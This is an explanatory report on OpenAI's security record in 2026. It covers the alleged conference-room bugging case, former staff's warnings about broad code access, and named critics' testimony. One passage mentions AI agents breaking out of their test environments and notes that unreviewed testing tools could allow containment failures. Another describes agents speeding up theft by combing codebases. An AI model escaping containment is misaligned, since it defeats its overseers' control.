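# OpenAI's security record before the November 2026 reports of staff warnings

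## The recording device found at OpenAI in September 2026

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. On October 9 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, and four days later federal prosecutors made their accusations public. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection for his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. In November former employees told Reuters that the episode had not surprised them, because staff had warned about weak security for years.

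OpenAI had known about the device for almost two weeks when the public heard of it in October. Some of the most incriminating evidence dates from that period.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from documents that prosecutors, defence lawyers or investigators wrote for a court. The first is a criminal complaint, a sworn statement of allegations that opens a US federal case but is not a finding of guilt. An FBI agent set out the supporting evidence in an affidavit, a written statement under oath. Most of the later filings are arguments over bail, where prosecutors have reason to stress the danger and defence lawyers to play it down.

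### The discovery and the camera footage

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. OpenAI personnel found the recorder in a USB port, concealed in toilet paper, and determined that someone had installed it on or about September 28. If that date is right, the recorder was in place for about two days.

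Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, according to Fortune's report on the affidavit, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Company leaders met there, and government officials and business partners came there for briefings. The recorder was a Seeed XIAO ESP32-S3 Sense, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card, from a manufacturer in Shenzhen. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and designed to evade detection, according to the Associated Press story *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (ABC News, 2026). The board itself is a commercial product, so any sophistication must have been in the software and the concealment.

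OpenAI had no camera in the room when the device was installed, so no footage shows the installation. Investigators do have footage from elsewhere in the offices, which Gioino reported placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. On September 28 he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. The device's firmware, the software that runs on the board, dates from the same day. Prosecutors also say he had no authority to enter the room or join meetings in it. Being near a room in one's own workplace is weak evidence by itself, but his presence there on ten days is harder to explain.

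The footage from after the discovery is stronger. OpenAI went to the FBI, and by October 5 the room had a camera. At 1:20 that afternoon it recorded a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, checking behind the television. The same day he allegedly left a bag in a printer room. Security staff found his wallet, his identity card and a second Seeed board in it, and removed the board. Alfozan collected the bag from lost property around noon the next day. He then wrote to the company about "stolen" items, including a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses, but the list that Gioino quotes from his message does not include a circuit board.

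It is less certain that the device recorded anything than the first announcements implied. The Department of Justice described its contents as encrypted, but the FBI agent wrote in an affidavit only that they "may have been" encrypted. OpenAI had made a forensic copy of the memory card and could not recover or decrypt any files on it. The prosecution does not have to prove that the device recorded anything, because the charge of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications also covers attempts.

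In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. If that is correct, somebody did record OpenAI's conversations. But the dates don't fit well with a recorder installed around September 28. Either the recordings from the first weeks of the month came from another device or method, or OpenAI's estimate of the installation date is too late. In both cases the eavesdropping would have gone on for weeks before anyone noticed, and the two days between installation and discovery would understate how long OpenAI took to detect it.

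### The alleged searches and prompts

The rest of the original case relies on logs from two AI tools. The first is a productivity agent, an AI assistant for OpenAI's staff. About six weeks before the chatbot prompts of late September, Alfozan allegedly asked it which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where external partners usually met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, also lists building addresses and calendars among the subjects of his queries.

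Most of these are questions an employee might ask to book a meeting. They look sinister mainly because of what prosecutors say came next, and a jury may or may not read them that way. They bear more directly on OpenAI's security, because an assistant that can search a company's rooms and calendars also helps employees who plan to misuse it. Fortune asked OpenAI whether the queries had set off any alert before staff found the device, but received no answer before publication.

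The second set of logs comes from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife, whom the government has not charged. Between September 24 and September 30, someone used this account to build "a continuous audio recorder" with live listening and an encrypted memory card. Other prompts were for a USB connection that would carry only power. A recorder built this way draws power from a television without exchanging data with it. This fits the prosecutors' claim that Alfozan rigged the device so that the television's settings would not reveal it, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes further prompts about control through a web browser. If that feature worked, whoever operated the recorder could have listened in, and perhaps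 collected the recordings, without returning to the room.

The prompts also mention a second and a third unit. OpenAI has said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to put listening devices elsewhere in the office, and the board in the bag also suggests this. Investigators infer that he typed the prompts because the account referred to his personal chatbot account, and the two accounts shared identifiers and internet addresses. The defence can contest that inference at trial.

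### The Saudi contacts and the defence's answer

On October 18 prosecutors filed a memo arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail. They wrote that throughout 2025 and 2026 he had been in frequent contact over WhatsApp with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on October 5, the day the camera recorded him behind the television. The royal wanted him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. One message in May 2026 read "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Investigators found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on September 13, about an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son.

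If the recorder is set aside, Alfozan appears to have been considering a job offer in his home country. The messages that prosecutors have quoted are about recruitment, and none contains a request for information from OpenAI. As of October 19, prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

Alfozan's travel plans can also be read in two ways. He held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest. His lawyers said that he had bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation and that the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave there. They pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. One of his lawyers had already told Fortune that the allegations were "wholly out of character" (Forlini,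 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

His wife and infant son left the country the day after the arrest, on a ticket that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, includes the defence's explanation that the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. It should be possible to check this explanation. The Saudi consulate's offer to cover his entire bail is harder to explain by family ties, but governments do help citizens jailed abroad, and the offer is little evidence of whether anyone in Riyadh knew about the recorder beforehand.

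The government has charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, not with espionage or theft. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Senior officials described the case in much broader terms than the charge supports. In the October 13 announcement, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and US Attorney Craig Missakian spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology".

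The U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury in the same federal court convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, after he took thousands of pages of Google's confidential AI material for the benefit of China. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must connect the theft to a foreign government. They don't need that link to convict Alfozan of the wiretap count, so a guilty verdict could still leave open whether anyone directed him.

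### Detention, plea and release

Alex Tse, a magistrate judge (a federal judge who handles early steps such as bail), heard the arguments on October 19 and kept Alfozan in custody. He found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear for trial, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The consulate's offer did not help the defence. Tse asked whether the offer would stand "even if I set it at $10 million" and compared it to a blank cheque.

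Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6. The defence asked for a speedy trial, and on November 17 Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also presided over Ding's trial, set the January date. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reported that Chhabria was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors had until November 24 to hand over FBI reports. They also objected to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

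On November 24 Tse changed his mind about bail. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." The defence had told him that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating, and cited the audio files, many of which they said contained discussions of "what may be trade secrets". Both positions can be true, because a recording of a sensitive meeting does not by itself prove trade-secret theft. The government would have to show that the information legally counts as a trade secret and that the person meant to exploit it.

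The terms of Alfozan's release were a $1 million bond, an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. He was to pay $500,000 of the bond and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that by early December federal prosecutors were asking a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia.

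### The case in security terms

Security specialists would class this case as a matter of operational security, the everyday practices that protect an organisation's secrets, systems and premises from unauthorised people. At OpenAI these include the rule about who may use the executive conference room, the cameras in the corridors, and the habit of checking unattended bags. None of these measures involves advanced technology, and most depend on people following the rules.

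If the allegations are true, the case is also an example of an insider threat, which is harm done by someone who already has legitimate access, such as an employee. Alfozan's job gave him access to the building and to the assistant, which could look up rooms and calendars. Defences against outsiders do little in such cases, but compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee to the information that their work requires, can help. OpenAI had compartmentalised the conference room, at least formally, since an engineer on a product team had no work-related reason to be there. If prosecutors are right, he got in anyway. He also allegedly learned from the assistant where the important meetings took place, which his work hardly required him to know.

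The microphone probably could not have captured OpenAI's most valuable assets, such as model weights, the numerical values that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but they can't be picked up by listening to a meeting. Executives' conversations can still reveal research results, product plans and dealings with governments. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also alleged in late November that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. OpenAI's October statement may have sounded broader than it was, but the allegations need not contradict it, because a company has many confidential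 documents that are not weights, source code or customer records.

All of this concerns how OpenAI protects its secrets from people. Keeping its AI systems from doing harm is a separate problem, with its own defences and history of warnings, and the recorder found behind a television is not evidence that the company was handling that problem well or badly.

It is hard to judge from this one case how badly OpenAI's security failed. Staff found the device, and within days the company had a suspect on camera and the FBI was involved. The company dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest. But an unauthorized person apparently entered the executives' room unnoticed, and if the recordings on his computer are what prosecutors say they are, he had been listening for most of September. A determined employee might manage the same at a well-run company. The affidavit and the bail filings cover what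 one man did over a few months, and they do not show whether earlier lapses at OpenAI made it easier for him. Answering that requires looking at what staff had reported before September 2026 and how the company responded.

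## What former employees told Reuters in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, three weeks after prosecutors made the bugging case public, Reuters published an account of earlier complaints about security at OpenAI, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The account opens with "a number of former employees" who were not surprised to hear about the recording device. Reuters did not say how many.

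The detailed claims come mainly from five people whom Reuters described as "familiar with the matter". Some may be among the former employees who were unsurprised, but the phrase could also cover current staff, advisers or contractors. OpenAI answered some claims directly and others only in general terms.

| Claim | Number of sources | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 | Five | The company invests heavily in security |
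| Some staff concluded that management put keeping pace with rivals ahead of security | Five, reporting the view of "some staffers" | The same general reply |
| Anybody with access to the code could see details of unrelated projects | Five | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories, and the shared one contains no model weights |
| OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack | Five | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
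| Internal tools for testing AI systems did not always get regular security reviews | Three | The tools now get regular reviews |

The figure of three testing tools comes from Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI: Reuters reveals internal security alerts* (2026).

### The warnings to leaders and the board

According to the five, staff argued that OpenAI's controls were very lax and that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. Reuters said only that the first of these warnings came before ChatGPT's release, and did not name the leaders or directors who heard them.

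Setting aside a warning in early 2022 was more defensible than doing so in 2025, because before ChatGPT, OpenAI was smaller and much less famous, and fewer spies and thieves had a reason to target it. The five said that complaints went on for years, but it isn't clear how many came after the company had become an obvious target.

Some of the staff left these conversations thinking management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Anthropic first released its chatbot to the public in 2023, so this impression probably dates mostly from after ChatGPT's launch. It is also a judgement about other people's motives, and Reuters heard it partly at second hand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a similar argument under his own name.

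The staff could be right about the priorities even if OpenAI's leaders weren't careless. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), Reuters' sources acknowledged that extra controls take engineering time, slow the work down, and could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. Reuters added that fairly open research habits help both companies recruit people and encourage creative work. An executive who turned down a new control after weighing all this could seem indifferent to the employee who had asked for it.

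Reuters asked OpenAI about the concerns and the view that management had not acted on them. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, said OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". She neither denied that employees had given warnings nor explained what leaders did about them. She mostly addressed the company's present security, although the complaint is largely about the past.

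In 2024, OpenAI had answered more directly about its early years. "We started investing in security years before ChatGPT," said Matt Knight, then its head of security, in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. Knight and the five sources can both be right, because a company can spend money on security for years and some of its staff can still find the results inadequate.

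### How a monorepo spreads access

The five said that OpenAI stored most of its code in a monorepo, a single shared repository for many projects. A repository stores code and a record of every change to it. Many companies give each project its own repository, with its own list of people who may open it. Anybody who could open OpenAI's monorepo could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

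Engineers like monorepos partly because they make shared code easier to fix. Suppose twenty products use the same login code and an engineer finds a flaw in it. If each product has its own repository and its own copy of the code, twenty teams have to install the corrected version, and some will put it off. In a monorepo, the engineer can correct the code and adjust all twenty products in a single change. Automatic tests can then show at once whether the change has broken anything. New staff can also search the whole repository to see how colleagues have solved a problem.

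A monorepo with many readers is not a security lapse in itself. Google has used one for most of its history. Potvin and Levenberg (2016) wrote in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* that the shared codebase had served the company well for more than 16 years. The paper's abstract describes it as visible to most of Google's software developers.

Google's version does have safeguards, however. MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues, in student slides also titled *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, note that the system logs who reads and changes the code and can limit access to individual files. About 25,000 developers shared it at the time. Logs make it easier to spot an engineer who suddenly reads the code of forty unrelated projects. But they don't prevent every theft, and Linwei Ding still stole from Google, though what he took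 may not have come from the code store.

Other systems control access less precisely. Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, normally gives people access to a whole repository, so someone allowed to read one folder can copy all the others, including old versions of files. A password that an engineer pasted into the code by mistake and deleted the next day may still be in the history.

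The access that Reuters' sources described at OpenAI sounds broad rather than compartmentalised. A dishonest engineer who works on a billing page could read about research projects without breaking into anything, and so could an outsider who stole that engineer's login. The Hacker News (2026) reported in September that security researchers had taken over several OpenAI employees' accounts in a test and then reached an internal code repository. Companies usually require a colleague to approve code changes, which makes sabotage harder but doesn't stop a thief who only wants to read.

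OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. The five had said "most" of the code, so the two accounts agree that the monorepo does not hold all of it, but they differ on how sensitive the shared code is.

If the weights are stored elsewhere, copying the monorepo would not give a thief a finished model, but it might still show them how to build one. Training code shows how a company prepares its data and spreads a training run over thousands of chips, which a rival with enough computing power could use. OpenAI has not said what it counts as a critical detail, so it is unclear how much of this its monorepo reveals. The two accounts may also cover different periods, because the five were partly describing how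 OpenAI had stored its code in the past, while the company was describing its arrangements in November 2026.

### Research documents, Slack and Calvin French-Owen's essay

The five also said OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some employees worried that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. Such documents can be more useful to a thief than the code itself because they explain in ordinary language what researchers tried and why. They may also record failed experiments, and knowing about those can save a competitor months of work.

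OpenAI said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. This makes the sources a little more credible, since at least one of them conceded a point in the company's favour. The restrictions also support the claim about the past, because OpenAI must have allowed more access before it introduced them.

A former engineer had publicly described both the monorepo and the reliance on Slack more than a year earlier. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, published an essay about it under his own name on July 15, 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quoted his description of a "giant monorepo" written mostly in Python. "Everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack," French-Owen wrote in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. He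 remembered getting about ten emails in all his time at the company.

French-Owen was describing a workplace, not warning about its security. He was struck by how untidy the monorepo was. It contained both polished libraries by engineers with ten years at Google and throwaway experiments by people who had just finished their doctorates, and nobody enforced a common style.

His essay is good evidence that the monorepo existed and that staff communicated almost entirely on Slack. He joined a year and a half after ChatGPT launched, so the essay can't confirm that anyone complained about either before the launch. It is also unclear from the essay how much staff could read. Gizmodo's account of it describes a secretive company that divided information among several Slack workspaces with layers of permissions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that anyone could find anything. Slack may have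 been better protected than the code, or OpenAI may have restricted Slack access further before he arrived.

OpenAI's internal secrecy did not always keep information from outsiders. French-Owen regularly read news about the company in the press before it was announced to staff. Some of these stories may have come from authorised briefings, but people with access to restricted plans were probably also talking to reporters.

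He also gave figures on the company's growth, though for a different reason. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when he joined and more than 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30 percent by length of service. If the access rules stayed the same during that year, about three times as many people could read the monorepo by the end of it, and most of them were new. Rules that suit a small laboratory where colleagues know one another are much riskier in a company of that size. The staff who complained early may have been objecting to rules that were still fairly safe at the time and became dangerous as OpenAI hired more people.

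### What AI agents change

Reuters described OpenAI's monorepo as dense and complicated, which may once have put off some attackers. A thief who copied it would have needed time and expertise to find the valuable parts in a huge amount of inconsistent code, most of it of no interest. French-Owen's description makes this plausible, since even insiders found some of the code strange.

This protection was accidental, and AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on their own, have weakened it. To find out how a company selects its training data, an agent can search the code for likely terms, open the matching files, follow their references to other files, and summarise what it finds. It can work through badly organised code without tiring, and a thief can set many agents to work on different folders at once. Reading that would have taken a skilled engineer weeks might then take hours, and the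 thief needs less technical knowledge to ask the right questions.

Speed also affects the chance of getting caught. An intruder who can find the important files in an afternoon leaves fewer traces than one who has to explore a company's systems by hand for weeks, and gives security staff less time to notice. The intruder could also copy everything and have agents sort through it elsewhere, though a very large download may itself set off an alarm.

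Employees' own AI tools raise a similar problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that many people at the company connect ChatGPT to Slack (quoted in Willison, 2026). Such an assistant can usually read whatever its user is allowed to read, including old documents and discussions that the user would never have come across. The bugging case may be an example. According to a court filing, Alfozan used a staff AI tool to look for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

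Reuters did not report that anyone had used agents to steal from the monorepo, so such theft is a risk and not a known loss. Agents can also help protect the code, for example by searching it for forgotten passwords or by flagging employees who read far outside their own projects. But a company has to set up these measures deliberately, while the confusing state of the code gave some protection without any effort. Permissions that were too broad in 2022 are more dangerous in 2026, even if nobody has changed them.

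### Testing tools without regular reviews

Fewer people supported the last claim. Three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital. EconoTimes says the complaint was about the internal environments where OpenAI tests its models. A security review looks for weaknesses that the person making a change may have missed. Researchers often change their tools in a hurry to get an experiment running, and a shortcut such as an open network connection can stay in place long after the experiment ends.

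An outsider might use a weakness of this kind to get into OpenAI's systems and steal information. An AI system under test might also use it to get out of its test environment, which would be a failure of containment. Reuters presented the missing reviews as part of a story about protecting OpenAI's technology from spies and thieves. OpenAI's agents did break out of their test environments in 2026, but the three sources' complaint does not show that a missing review was the cause.

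OpenAI told Reuters that its internal tools now receive regular reviews, which suggests that they did not always. The company did not say when the reviews began, so it is unclear whether it acted on a warning or only after something had gone wrong.

### How reliable the accounts are

The former employees' lack of surprise is the weakest evidence in the Reuters report. After an event, people tend to remember having expected it (hindsight bias). Former employees who heard about a recorder behind a television could easily have connected it with an old complaint about code access, although the two have little in common. Those who were surprised also made a less interesting story. Reuters did not report how many were unsurprised or what jobs they had held, and a few dozen people from the security team would be much stronger evidence than a few of the thousands who have worked at OpenAI.

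The claims about the monorepo and Slack are better supported. They concern arrangements that anyone with an account could see, and French-Owen had described the same systems under his own name. OpenAI did not dispute that the monorepo exists, or say that most engineers can't read projects outside their own work. It said instead that much of the most sensitive work is elsewhere.

The early warnings are harder to assess. Reuters attributed them to people's recollections, some of which go back four years or more. Its sources had reasons to stay anonymous, since staff at AI companies can face legal or professional trouble for speaking to reporters. But readers therefore can't check whether the five had separate experiences or had all heard about the same few conversations, or whether any of them had a grievance or financial interest. An email or the minutes of a board meeting would resolve much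 of this uncertainty.

Even if all five are right, their account does not explain how the recorder got into the conference room. Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown that the practices in the Reuters report led to the device or to any leak. The accounts also do not establish that OpenAI left every old warning unanswered. Two people told Reuters the company had begun to change its approach, and one of them said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, before anyone found the device.

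### What was new in the report

Reuters wrote that "certain details" of the warnings had not appeared before. The most important is the claim that the warnings began before ChatGPT and reached the board. The sources also described how far access to the monorepo extended and raised the complaint about reviews of testing tools.

The general criticism was already public. The New York Times had reported the theft of OpenAI secrets in 2024. On September 29, 2026, it published another article, which Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Employees and independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI did not prioritize security, and the researchers said they had found flaws that would have let them see its internal code. The newspaper also viewed emails in which two employees warned executives, mainly about the monitoring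 of AI models during tests, which is a separate issue from protecting the company's secrets.

That article came out about a day before OpenAI staff found the recorder and two weeks before the public heard of it, so the discovery could not have influenced the article's criticism.

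## Security warnings made under employees' own names

Reuters' sources were anonymous, but three other former employees have criticised OpenAI's security under their own names. Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job in April 2024, after sending board members a memo about foreign espionage. William Saunders resigned in February 2024 and testified to the US Senate that September. Will DePue resigned in April 2026 and wrote about security on X.

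Aschenbrenner's and Saunders's security warnings concern people who might steal OpenAI's models and methods. Both worked on keeping advanced AI systems under control, and they have separately criticised OpenAI on that subject.

### Aschenbrenner's memo and the board

Aschenbrenner was an early member of OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he described what had happened in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

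He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He was mainly worried about China. Algorithmic secrets are the methods for training a model, which a foreign laboratory could use to build its own.

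He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI suffered what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He believes they then pressed management about security. Management let him know it was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

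By this account, managers accepted the criticism as long as it stayed below board level. That is a serious allegation, because directors can't oversee management if employees get into trouble for telling them about problems. A formal warning is a strong response to a memo that, by the same account, most of its first readers had called helpful, even though executives sometimes have fair reasons to object when staff go around them. For example, directors may hear one employee's view without hearing what the company is already doing about the problem.

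Aschenbrenner said that human resources also called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", according to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*. Neither side has published the memo, so it is impossible to tell what prompted the word "racist". Warning about the Chinese government is not racist, but a proposal to treat Chinese colleagues as suspects would be, and could also be illegal. The Star notes that federal and California law forbid OpenAI from barring people from jobs because of their nationality. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's account suggests that he made such a proposal.

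The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, connected the memo with a hacker's intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. That timing is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's likely start date. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, just before his equity "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If the usual year applied, he joined around April 2023 at the earliest, the same month executives told staff about the intrusion. He would have had little or no time to write a memo several weeks before the incident.

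He may have meant a different incident or misremembered the order of events, or his vesting cliff may have come later than usual. OpenAI has acknowledged that he raised security concerns, so the memo itself is not in doubt. But the dates weaken the idea that he predicted the 2023 intrusion.

His account also matches only part of what Reuters reported. He is a named example of an employee who took security concerns to the board, but he had not yet joined OpenAI at the time of the earliest warnings, which Reuters' sources placed before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

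### The dismissal and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. According to NDTV, he told Patel that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures future AI would need, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive material first, and that staff often shared documents this way.

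He said that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to one line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work, by 2027 or 2028. He considered this public information because the company had already announced that it wanted to solve the superalignment problem within four years. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to, and objected to his conversations with outsiders about AI policy.

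Before Aschenbrenner's dismissal, a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and security, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He was one of very few employees who had not signed a letter calling for Altman's return. According to thezvi, he agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for independent replacements.

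He says OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning".

OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. In July 2024 Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, but did not say which.

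| Point | Aschenbrenner's account | OpenAI's July 2024 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether he raised security concerns | He wrote a memo and sent it to board members | Accepts that he raised concerns |
| How good the security was | Far too weak to stop foreign theft | Disagrees with "many" of his later claims, without naming any |
| The warning from human resources | He received one for sending the memo to the board | No comment |
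| The document he shared | It contained nothing confidential | No comment |
| Why he lost his job | The document was the official reason, but the memo turned a warning into a dismissal | The concerns he raised did not lead to it |

OpenAI specifically disputes only the last point, and even there the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first. If OpenAI treated the shared document as a second offence after the earlier warning, a spokesperson could truthfully say that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not cause his dismissal, and Aschenbrenner could truthfully say that he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI may also distinguish between the concerns, which it says it appreciated, and his decision to take them to the board.

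If that happened, the company's denial was technically correct but left out something important. A dismissal letter or notes from the final meeting could show whether it did. OpenAI's silence on the other points is weak evidence either way, since companies rarely discuss personnel matters in detail.

Some press reports also made the alleged leak sound worse than the one Aschenbrenner described. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. Patel also referred to The Information's report in the interview, but mentioned only leaking, not journalists. Giving company secrets to a reporter would justify dismissal much more than asking three researchers for comments, and OpenAI has not publicly said which it meant.

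### What Aschenbrenner knew and why a sceptic might doubt him

Aschenbrenner witnessed most of what he describes. He knows who he sent the memo to, what human resources told him, and what he heard on the day he lost his job. He is less well placed to judge OpenAI's defences. He had studied mathematics, statistics and economics, and he worked on controlling AI systems, not on computer security. He could see which files he and his colleagues could open, but he may not have known how the security team watched for intruders.

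His claim that a foreign government could have stolen the company's most important secrets is therefore an inference. It is plausible, because state hackers have broken into companies with far more security staff than OpenAI had in 2023. A month before the Times article, Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal networks. But this also makes the claim less damning, because a young AI company could have had reasonable security for its size and still been vulnerable to hackers that Microsoft couldn't keep out.

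A sceptic would point out that Aschenbrenner had an obvious grievance over his dismissal and a case to promote. By the time of the interview, he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI and had written a series of essays about its future. He told Patel that companies in a commercial race were unfit to handle such powerful technology and that China might steal the weights. A story about OpenAI punishing an employee for worrying about Chinese spies supported this argument well. Patel was also an acquaintance from Aschenbrenner's student days and not a hostile interviewer.

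But he wrote the memo before he was dismissed, so his grievance can't explain it. According to thezvi, he also gave up equity worth close to $1 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit documents. Someone who only wanted to hurt the company might have done the same, though it was an expensive way to do it. His refusal is good evidence that he wanted to be free to speak, but it doesn't show that he remembers every conversation accurately. Thezvi is very critical of OpenAI and finds the story credible, yet still reminds readers that it is only one side.

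### What Saunders told the Senate

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI as an alignment researcher. His group eventually turned into the superalignment team, so he and Aschenbrenner were colleagues for a time. On September 17, 2024, he was one of four witnesses before the Senate's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

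Saunders's claim about security is more specific than Aschenbrenner's. Saunders (2024) said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4. He added that the company did not prioritize internal security, although it publicly claimed to take it seriously.

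Saunders described an opportunity for an insider to steal a model, but did not allege that anyone had done so or tried to. Outsiders who took over an engineer's account could perhaps have used the same weaknesses, though he did not argue this.

He also gave no dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and he left in February 2024 after three years at the company, so the period in which the finished model was exposed must fall within his last year and a half there. The other "long periods" may have been earlier and involved older models. His use of the plural suggests that OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and others appeared later, but he did not explain it.

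OpenAI still had only a little over 1,000 employees three months after Saunders left, so "hundreds of engineers" would have been a large share of the company. If his number was right, ordinary technical staff could have exploited these weaknesses, not only a few administrators with special privileges.

In the transcript of the spoken version (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*), Saunders instead refers to hundreds of other "employees", which would also include people outside engineering. The written text is more reliable because he prepared it in advance and the transcript contains obvious errors.

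Saunders described restrictions that existed but did not work, while the complaints that Reuters later reported were mainly about permissions that were too broad. A company may have good reasons to share its code widely, but it would not want hundreds of engineers to be able to bypass the controls on its most valuable models.

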